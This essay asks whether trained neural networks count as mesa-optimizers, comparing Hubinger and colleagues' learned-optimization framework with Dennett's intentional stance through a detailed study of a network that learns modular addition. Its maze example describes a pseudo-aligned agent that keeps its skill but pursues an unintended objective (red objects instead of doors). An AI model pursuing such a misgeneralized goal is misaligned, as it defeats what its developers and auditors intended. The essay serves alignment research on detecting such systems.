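# When Is a Trained Network an Optimizer? Intentional-Stance Descriptions and Mechanistic Criteria

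## What do "optimizer", "mesa-optimizer" and "intentional stance" mean?

In machine learning, an optimizer is a procedure that adjusts a model step by step until the model scores well on some measure. A mesa-optimizer is a model produced by such a procedure that runs an optimization process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because they worried that such a model might pursue something other than what its makers intended. "Intentional stance" is an older term, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

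A small neural network that only adds pairs of numbers can be described as "trying" to give the right answer. The description predicts the network's behavior very well, since anyone who adopts it and can add will foresee almost every output. If that were enough to make the network an optimizer, "mesa-optimizer" would mean roughly the same thing as "trained network", because nearly every trained network does well at something, and an observer who knows what that is can always describe it as what the network wants.

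### A network that adds

The adding network is a real one, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which comes to 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. It also stresses that the network had only worked examples to learn from, without the rules of addition or a definition of "modulo".

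A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes lists of numbers as input, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies simple fixed functions to the sums, and passes the results to the next stage, which performs a similar calculation. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind today's language models. Based on the layer sizes they report, it has a little over 200,000 weights.

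A forward pass is one run of this calculation from input to output, with the weights held fixed. Here the input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the output is a list of 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer from 0 to 112. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit, which for 55 and 71 is 13. The forward pass ends with the logits, and picking the highest is a separate step that a line of ordinary code can do.

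Before training, the weights are random and the logits are useless. The loss measures how bad the logits are with a single number, which is large when the correct answer's logit is not well above the others and close to zero when it is far above them. Gradient descent computes whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,800 pairs, and repeated the adjustment 40,000 times. By the end, the network was right on nearly all the other pairs too. After training, the weights stay fixed, and no part of a forward pass uses the loss.

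The network is an unusually clean test case. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can run them all and record every output. Nanda and colleagues also worked out how it computes its answers. If two people know all this and still disagree about whether the network is an optimizer, they must mean different things by the word, since they already have all the evidence about its behavior.

### What makes a system an optimizer

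Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The objective function is a rule that assigns each candidate a score. The system itself must contain this rule; it isn't enough that an observer could write one down. The system must also use the scores to select the better candidates.

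Gradient descent meets this definition. Its candidates are the possible settings of the weights, its objective is the loss, and each step replaces the current setting with a slightly better one. It never lists all the settings, because there are far too many, so a search in this sense need not be exhaustive. A planning program also qualifies, since it considers possible plans and picks those that do well by its objective. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a neural network that qualifies. Its designers built in a tree search, so the network works through possible future states as part of estimating how good an action is. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned that training might produce something similar without anyone intending it.

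Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically implements, and not on its input-output behavior. For example, a lookup table could add a and b modulo 113 by storing all 12,769 answers. A short program could instead go through every number c from 0 to 112, score it 1 if a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and 0 otherwise, and return the c with the highest score. The table and the program give the same output on every input, but only the program is an optimizer by the definition, because only the program has candidates, an objective and a selection among candidates by score. The program is not a mesa-optimizer, though, because a person wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer.

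The trained network's outputs match those of the table and the program almost everywhere, so we can't tell from them which of the two it resembles. Hubinger and colleagues write that image classifiers have been optimized to make few errors but "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization", any more than a bottle cap is. The adding network is also a classifier, one that sorts pairs of numbers into 113 classes, which creates a presumption that it is not an optimizer. The presumption is weak because Hubinger and colleagues only assert the claim about image classifiers, and they qualify it with "in general". On their own view, the only way to check it for a particular network is to look inside that network.

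A sharper definition would make it easier to look inside a network for an optimizer. The current definition is clear enough for a program with a line of code marked "objective". A trained network has 200,000 numbers instead, and the definition does not specify what arrangement of them would count as an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'" and that this, together with the difficulty of reading networks, makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

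### Base, mesa and behavioral objectives

When a trained model is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the optimizer that trained it. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select a model. The mesa-optimizer is the trained model, in the case where the algorithm it runs is an optimization algorithm. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above".) They warn against picturing the mesa-optimizer as a smaller agent inside the network, since the term refers to the network itself. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the model's own search uses. It is whatever gradient descent happened to find that led to good performance in training, and no programmer specifies it.

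Hubinger and colleagues also define the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by what it does. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer from behavior the reward for which that behavior would be a good strategy. Hubinger and colleagues add that arguably every system has a behavioral objective, even a brick, although for many systems it only restates the behavior.

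Their example of how these objectives can come apart is a maze. An agent learns to find its way through mazes, and the base objective pays 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. So a second objective, which pays 1 for reaching something red, gives the same score on every training run, and nothing in training favors one over the other. Now put the agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects lie about that are not doors. It may go to the blue door, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. It may instead go, with undiminished skill, to the red objects. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, and this is the outcome that worries them, because the agent's competence has carried over to the new maze and the intended objective has not. (It may also just blunder into walls, which is a failure of a more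 familiar kind.)

The maze example also shows that a network can have a behavioral objective without having a mesa-objective. Suppose the agent heads for red things. One network might do this by predicting where various routes lead, scoring each by whether it ends at something red, and choosing the best. That network has a mesa-objective. Another might have learned reflexes that turn it toward any red patch in view and steer it around walls, without comparing routes or scoring anything. In simple mazes the two could move identically, and an observer would attribute to both the behavioral objective of reaching red things, but only the first would be a mesa-optimizer.

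For the adding network, the base objective is low loss on the training pairs, and the natural behavioral objective is to give the correct sum. The network has a mesa-objective only if it runs a search. The blue doors have no counterpart here, because the network accepts no inputs beyond the 12,769 pairs and gives the correct sum for nearly all of them.

### Three ways to predict a machine

The word "trying" in the opening description is an example of what Dennett calls the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict what an alarm clock will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. This is laborious, but it is the only way to predict what would happen if the clock were filled with liquid helium. From the design stance, we ignore the mechanism and assume that the clock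 will work as designed, so an alarm set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the clock as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. We would then say that the clock rings because it wants its owner up at seven and believes that it is now seven. The intentional stance is unnecessary for an alarm clock, since the design stance gives the same prediction more simply.

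In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) observed that the best chess programs of the day had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program. A human opponent did better to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett described the choice of stance as pragmatic. Calling the computer an intentional system meant only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it made its moves predictable, not that it really had them. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he went further and argued that any system whose behavior can be predicted reliably and in quantity by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", subject to some conditions meant to exclude objects such as lecterns.

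Neither version mentions search. Dennett was explaining belief and desire, not defining an optimizer, but his examples can still be compared with those of Hubinger and colleagues. They agree on chess programs that search through moves. Dennett's strategy predicts what these programs do, and Hubinger and colleagues count them as optimizers because they use tree search. The two accounts differ on plants. Dennett remarks that his strategy works even for them, since a gardener in a place with late spring storms does well to plant apple varieties that are slow to conclude that spring has come. Hubinger and colleagues use plants as an example of organisms that are not trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

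People can still describe a thing in intentional terms after they learn how it works. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses tiny nickel spheres that physicists floated on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snakes, and a snake with a plastic bead for a head swam around picking up stray spheres, growing and speeding up as it went. Beim Graben considers the physics completely understood, yet finds it almost inevitable to describe the snakes as hungry predators. Similarly, people can still describe the adding network as trying to be right when they have a full account of its arithmetic. If that description is the wrong basis for calling the network an optimizer, it must be for some reason other than that the description fails.

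### Why an auditor would care

Hubinger and colleagues introduced their vocabulary with two dangers in mind. A system might run a powerful search that nobody intended and take extreme actions in the process. Or the search might be wanted but directed at the wrong objective, as with the agent that goes for red. They therefore wanted a method for telling whether a system performs optimization and what it optimizes for, and they noted that this is hard to verify formally because optimization has no formal specification.

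An auditor who has to check a few hundred trained networks for optimizers before their release might have time to study only about ten of them closely. If "optimizer" means a system that one can successfully describe as trying to do what its training rewarded, every network that works will qualify, whether it adds numbers or makes plans. The auditor will learn only that training succeeded, which the test scores had already shown, and still won't know which ten to study. A definition can also be too narrow and miss a dangerous network that runs no recognizable search.

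## What does a network trained on modular addition compute?

Whether the network trained on modular addition is an optimizer in the narrow sense depends on the algorithm it runs, which Nanda and colleagues recovered from its weights. The network turns each input into angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer by how close that answer's angles are to the sum. Later researchers have kept this outline but revised the account of how the network does the addition.

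### Addition by angles

We can picture addition modulo p on a clock dial with p positions, where the number x sits at an angle of 2πx/p and 2π is a full turn. We can also use longer steps and put x at the angle 2πkx/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 3, counting from 0 up to p moves the hand around the dial three times. At any frequency, adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum modulo p, because full turns don't change the hand's position.

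A point on the dial has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Write w for 2πk/p. In the account of Nanda and colleagues, the network first converts its inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It then combines these by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum, which the network has reached without adding a and b as ordinary numbers. A third identity then gives a score to each candidate answer c:

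cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and lower otherwise, so the correct sum gets the highest score. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs, and the network stores them in its final weights. It does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results, so that the logit for c is approximately

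Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the frequencies k that the network uses and each αₖ is a positive weight.

### A worked case with p = 7

If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.97 for the sine. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

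The scores of the seven candidates, with every weight set to 1, are as follows.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

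With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, because each frequency gives a high score to a different pair of wrong answers and only the correct answer scores high on all three. One frequency would be enough to get every sum right, but the others widen the margin. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would repeat the scores of 3, 2 and 1.

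The margin matters more when p is large. For 55 + 71 modulo 113, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 13, a score of 1, but it also gives 21 a score of 0.998. A network with slightly inexact weights could easily confuse the two. Frequency 35 gives 21 a score of −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies clearly separates 13 from 21. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason their networks use several frequencies.

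### The evidence in the weights

The one-layer transformer is not designed to use angles. It first replaces each input with a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. Four attention heads then carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the inputs. Next, 512 neurons each compute a weighted sum and apply the ReLU function, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The final weights turn the neurons' outputs into the 113 logits.

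Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in these parts with the Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. There are 56 distinct frequencies when p is 113. Only six were present in the embedding at significant strength, and the later stages made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Which frequencies a network uses seems to depend on its random starting weights. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31.

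Waves in the weights might still be a by-product that the network does not rely on. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations, in which they removed or replaced part of the network and measured the effect on the loss. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers equal logits would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
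| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the final weights receive | 5.27 |

The five frequencies are both necessary and sufficient, since the network does worse than guessing without them and slightly better than the full network with only them. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits. The remaining 5% seems to be mostly noise, because the loss falls when the formula replaces the network's logits.

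A loss this small also rules out wrong answers. The loss on each pair depends on the probability that the network's logits give the right answer. If the network answers wrongly, that probability is at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. Averaged over the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set, a single error would bring the loss to at least about 0.00008, more than 300 times the reported figure.

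The evidence is weaker for the middle of the calculation. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the products in the first two identities, and that attention can do some of the multiplying. They did not explain how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative sums to zero do the rest, and later work has revised this part of their account.

### Grokking

The network first memorized the training pairs, which took about 1,400 steps, and learned the trigonometric method later. It kept failing on the other pairs until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization, called grokking, in 2022.

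Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They removed these frequencies from the logits at each stage and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rose between steps 1,400 and 9,400, which means that the network was increasingly relying on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorized. Its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed during those steps, then jumped between steps 9,400 and 14,000 as the remains of the memorized solution disappeared.

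Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. Memorizing thousands of pairs takes larger weights than storing a few waves, so weight decay favors the waves once both solutions fit the training pairs. Their networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, which differ in how efficiently they use weight.

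*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture of the memorizing stage. It studies a simpler network, without attention, trained to add modulo 23. In each neuron, every frequency began to grow from the start, and the one with the best combination of initial size and alignment eventually dominated. On this account, the memorized solution is already made of waves, but too many of them, and weight decay removes the extra ones. In this early stage, the network also got a pair right if it had trained on the same two numbers in the opposite order, so it was not quite memorizing like a lookup table. The two networks differ enough that this doesn't refute what Nanda and colleagues observed.

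In both cases, the network's internal calculation is different after grokking, but it gives the same answers to the training pairs as before, so testing it only on those pairs would not reveal the change.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The first two identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because the inputs determine how much of each input it passes on. To test what happens when attention can't multiply, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention constant in one of them, so that it could only average the two embeddings.

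That network learned to add as well. Zhong and colleagues called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoint lies on a line through the center of the dial, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, which gives the method its name. The drawback is that the midpoint moves toward the center as a and b get further apart on the dial. If they are exactly opposite, it falls on the center, and the direction is lost. The score for c becomes

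|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the inputs move apart. In the case of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer now gets 1.75 from the three frequencies instead of 3, and its nearest rivals get 0.22 instead of −0.5. The answer is still 2.

Zhong and colleagues checked the formulas by reducing the constant-attention network's embedding to one frequency at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one frequency to 91.4% with three, because inputs that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. They concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm for the same task.

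### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that the Clock and the Pizza are much more alike than they seemed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025) trained networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, on many values of p. In nearly all of them, the input to a first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons with formulas that included products of the two waves.

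The products can appear inside the neuron, when it applies its nonlinear function to the sum. With squaring, for example, (cos A + cos B)² contains the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The first part depends on the sum of the inputs, as the task requires, and the second depends on their difference, which is unwanted. He and colleagues found that ReLU plays the same role as squaring. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with squaring or the absolute value, the network still got every sum right. When they replaced it with cubing, which gives no term of this kind, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing for p = 23. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that waves in a and b passed through ReLU are sufficient for modular addition, with a probability of success that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

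Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between the two algorithms in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the neurons at a single frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They also compared hundreds of other trained networks and found the two designs almost indistinguishable in this respect. They write that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

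This is good evidence about what reaches the first layer of neurons, but it doesn't show that all the networks have the same logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies a measure from Zhong and colleagues that is near 1 when the correct answer's logit does not depend on a − b. The original Clock network scored 0.85 and the Pizza network 0.17, while the new networks, trained with p = 31, scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Both findings can be true, because a network can start by adding waves and still cancel the dependence on a − b before the logits. The paper also shows that the Clock and Pizza formulas each account for 81% of the variation in artificial logits generated from the other, so a good fit to one does not rule out the other.

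He and colleagues also worked out what the neurons compute together. Each neuron responds to one frequency and gives a noisy score to every answer, and the researchers compare the sum of these scores to a majority vote. For an idealized network that squares its inputs and uses every frequency equally, they proved that, up to a constant factor, the logit is p/2 − 1 at the correct answer a + b, p/4 − 1 at 2a and 2b, and −1 elsewhere. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, this gives 2.5 to the correct answer, 0.75 to 1 and 3, and −1 to the rest. The false peaks at 2a and 2b come from the unwanted dependence on a − b, and they are always lower than the peak at the correct answer.

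McCracken and colleagues give one description that covers all these variants. They compare the network to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, a neuron responds to a group of answers that lie near each other on its frequency's dial, and groups from several frequencies have only the correct answer in common. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p, which helps explain why a network can work with only five of the 56 frequencies.

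Later papers support the 2023 account's claim about the waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the cosines and sines of a + b in a network that reads its inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator that takes pictures of a and b and produces a picture of their sum. But the 2023 account's claim that a network multiplies the waves in its attention layer before passing them to the neurons now looks doubtful.

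### Two descriptions of the same network

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a small set of shared waves can represent the whole addition table, and the same few frequencies contribute to every answer. The trained network therefore doesn't store a separate entry for each pair, as a lookup table would. It scores all 113 candidate answers each time it runs, but whether this counts as a search depends on what a search requires.

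Suppose two people want to predict the network's answers. The first uses the trigonometric description. For each candidate from 0 to 112, she adds up five weighted cosines, and she predicts the candidate with the largest total. The second takes the intentional stance and says that the network is trying to output the right answer, so he works out the sum modulo 113 and predicts that answer. For 55 and 71, both predict 13, but she computes 565 cosines while he does one addition and one subtraction.

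She can also use her description to estimate the logits of the other 112 candidates, which he cannot do with his. But they will always predict the same answer. Because 113 is prime, each cosine reaches 1 only at the correct sum, so any positive weights give the correct sum the largest total. The network Nanda and colleagues studied is right on all 12,769 pairs, so both people predict every output correctly.

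## Why can any system be described as maximizing something?

Every system, even a brick, perfectly maximizes some objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede this and give the objective, which scores 1 if the actions taken are those that the system in fact takes and 0 otherwise. So although anyone who predicts the adding network by supposing that it is trying to be right will make no mistakes, we learn less about the network from this than it seems.

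### An objective for a brick

Write π(s) for what a system does in situation s. Let the utility U(s, a) of doing a in situation s be 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise. The proof that the system maximizes U takes two lines:

1. No action in any situation scores more than 1.
2. The system's own action scores 1 in every situation, so nothing it could have done instead would have scored higher.

The proof doesn't depend on what π is, so it works for bricks, bottle caps and chess champions. If the system acts at random, U can give 1 to every action the system has some chance of taking, and the proof still works.

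Hubinger and colleagues credit the construction to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which used it for a different purpose. That paper proposed training agents on a learned reward function, and it used the construction to show that a reward function that produces the intended behavior exists. It took the set H of all histories (records of an agent's actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as it should, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history was in H. As long as H is not empty, an agent that is optimal for this reward will stay inside H.

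In that setting the construction makes a substantive claim, because the user's intentions determine H before there is any agent, and an agent can fall outside it. Hubinger and colleagues in effect fill H with whatever the system itself does, so the claim that it maximizes U is true of every system. The claim is also useless for prediction, because an observer who wants to use U to predict the network's answer to 55 and 71 has to know which answer scores 1, and that requires already knowing what the network answers. Hubinger and colleagues call knowledge of such an objective "neither interesting nor useful".

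The same trick can also describe any system as perfectly minimizing a reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. It pairs U with a planner that always takes the action with the highest reward, and −U with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest. Both pairs generate the same behavior, so the brick can be described as a flawless maximizer of U or a flawless minimizer of −U. The paper argues that a preference for simplicity won't rule out such pairs, because any reward and planner that together generate the behavior must be at least about as complex as the behavior itself, and these pairs are hardly more complex than that.

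### Crediting a network with its training objective

"Trying to output the right answer" is a different sort of description from "maximizing a score for whatever the network actually outputs", although the two are easy to confuse once the network is finished. Because the network is right on every pair, an objective that gives 1 to its actual answer and an objective that gives 1 to the correct sum are the same mathematical function, with the same score for every candidate on every input.

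The two objectives differ in how an observer arrives at them. Arithmetic determines the correct sum independently of the network, so the network could fail to give it, and usually did before it grokked. At step 5,000, an observer who assumed the network was trying to add would have mispredicted most of the 12,769 answers. The behavior-copying objective, recomputed for the network at that step, would have fitted perfectly, as it would have at step 0, when the weights were random.

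Describing a system as maximizing "the right answer" is useful because the description is short and also predicts what the system will do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an observation from research on inverse reinforcement learning that a reward function giving every action the same reward makes all behaviors optimal. That function is also short to describe, but it doesn't predict which behavior a system will choose.

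| Objective | What it takes to state it | Could the network have failed at it? | Prediction for 55 + 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the network answers | A list of the network's answers | No | None, until someone runs the network |
| The same reward for every answer | A few words | No | None |
| 1 for the correct sum modulo 113 | A few words | Yes | 13 |

The charge of emptiness therefore isn't enough to dismiss the claim that the network is trying to be right. The claim is trivial because making it requires so little knowledge. Anyone who knows what task a network's makers trained it on, and that the training worked, can call that task its goal without knowing anything else about the network. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what its makers optimized it to do, from its "goal", which is what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Every AI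 system has a purpose. An observer who says the adding network is trying to be right has inferred a goal from its purpose, and could do the same for every network whose training succeeded.

We can rule out the behavior-copying objective by rejecting objectives built afterwards to fit the behavior. This rule doesn't exclude "the right answer", because the trainers could have written that objective down before training began.

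Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to be more likely than other systems to have a meaningful behavioral objective. Even if they are right, a system with such an objective isn't necessarily an optimizer, as the lookup table shows.

### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett met the same difficulty with beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, he considers the lectern in the lecture room. We could suppose that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all else to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett concedes that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

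Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power "that we did not antecedently have". We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. For people, animals and computers, the stance often gives predictions that we have no other practical way to get. A system therefore qualifies only if the intentional stance predicts its behavior better than the physical and design stances do, or equally well with less effort. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formal measure of how well a given utility function predicts what a system does.

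The complaint about tailoring applies to the behavior-copying objective, while the complaint about predictive power is relevant to the adding network. The intentional stance predicts that network's answers with far less work than the physical stance, or its nearest equivalent for software. It requires a single sum, whereas computing an answer from the weights takes more than 200,000 multiplications.

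For a network trained to add modulo 113, the intentional stance has no predictive advantage over the design stance. Dennett counts hearts and stamens as designed, so a network shaped by gradient descent should count too. From the design stance, we expect the network to add modulo 113 as it was trained to, so for 55 and 71 we predict 13. From the intentional stance, we suppose that the network believes its inputs are 55 and 71 and wants to output their sum modulo 113. We work out that the sum is 13 and conclude that a rational agent would output 13. Both predictions come from computing the same sum, so attributing a belief and a desire to the network only adds steps.

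In chess, by contrast, knowing only that a program was designed to win doesn't tell you what it will play. You also have to look at the board and work out which moves would help it win. Dennett remarks that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have anything to be said for them, so the intentional stance rules out most moves even when it can't pick out a single one. No one knows how to narrow the options this way without referring to the goal, because no known simple rule identifies good moves without considering what they lead to. For modular addition, a simple rule gives the output, which is also the goal.

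In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition that leads to a similar conclusion. He would allow intentional concepts only where they unify episodes that are otherwise disparate. "It will go after that rabbit somehow" does this, since an animal may go after a rabbit by many different movements, each with its own detailed explanation. The adding network's 12,769 runs are not disparate, because they all use the same weights and the same few frequencies, and one line of arithmetic describes them all.

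Dennett includes thermostats, which Bennett wanted to exclude. An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to understand a thermostat, but Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. He argues that these beliefs have very little content. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device makes its state a belief about heat. If we add the ability to see occupants shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, the device will suit fewer other jobs, and its states will be more fully about heating this room. Dennett sees these as differences of degree, with "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

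On that scale the adding network sits near the plain thermostat. It takes in two of 113 symbols and outputs scores for 113 symbols, with no other connection to the world. The same weights could equally well be used to tell the time on a 113-hour clock or to combine rotations of a 113-sided polygon. Dennett would therefore probably call the network a degenerate intentional system rather than group it with the lectern. Beim Graben would resist concluding that it has real beliefs, because he reads Dennett as giving only a necessary condition for being a true believer. Dennett's own wording counts against that reading, since he writes that reliable predictability from the intentional stance is "all there is to being a true believer".

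The network therefore fails Dennett's requirement if describing it in terms of goals has to work better than the design stance. If the description only has to work reliably over many cases, as it does for the thermostat, the network passes, and so does nearly every successfully trained system.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact standard. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with different amounts of random noise. The crudest way to transmit a frame is the bit map, which gives the color of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be described in far fewer bits by giving the rule and a list of exceptions. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that this description is no shorter than the bit map. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if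 some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The network's answers easily meet this standard. A list of 12,769 answers, each one of 113 numbers, takes about 87,000 bits. The expression "(a + b) % 113", which means the same thing in many programming languages, takes about 100 bits as ordinary text and yields the whole list. (The weights would be a poor way to send it. At 32 bits each, they come to more than six million bits.)

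The behavior-copying objective fails this standard because it names the behavior without compressing it. Dennett considers a parallel suggestion, that we send a frame by sending only its name, such as "F". He replies that a general system would need a name for every possible frame, and because each frame has 900 dots, the longest names would be 900 bits. Likewise, although "It does what that network does" looks shorter than any list, a system of names for every possible table of answers would need names of about 87,000 bits.

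But Dennett's standard is easy to meet. As the philosopher James McAllister points out, data contain many patterns, and we need a further argument to say which of them matter. Even the lectern meets the standard, since "it stays where it is" is far shorter than a record of its position at every moment, but we have no reason to describe this pattern in terms of belief and desire. The same holds for the network. Its answers clearly form a real pattern, but "it outputs the sum" and "it tries to output the sum" describe the same pattern, and the compression comes entirely from the arithmetic.

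We also can't infer from a real pattern what process produced it. Dennett made a second set of frames by nearly the reverse method. He scattered dots thickly around certain positions and thinly elsewhere, then sharpened the result until its edges looked much like those of the original bars. Close inspection could tell the two sets apart, but he thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bars. He makes a similar distinction in *True Believers*. He considers it certain that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behavior, but only plausible, and unproven, that a pattern of roughly the same shape inside the head produces it. Calling a network a mesa-optimizer is a claim of the second kind, about a pattern inside the network.

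### Does the source code make the stance idle?

A broader objection to any definition based on predictive usefulness is that it breaks down once we have the source code. Suppose we define an optimizer as a system that we can't usefully predict by mechanical calculation but can predict by assuming that it comes close to maximizing some objective. An auditor who obtains a chess program's code can then compute every move, including blunders she would miss if she assumed the program was rational. Under this definition, the program is no longer an optimizer for her but is still one for its opponent, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

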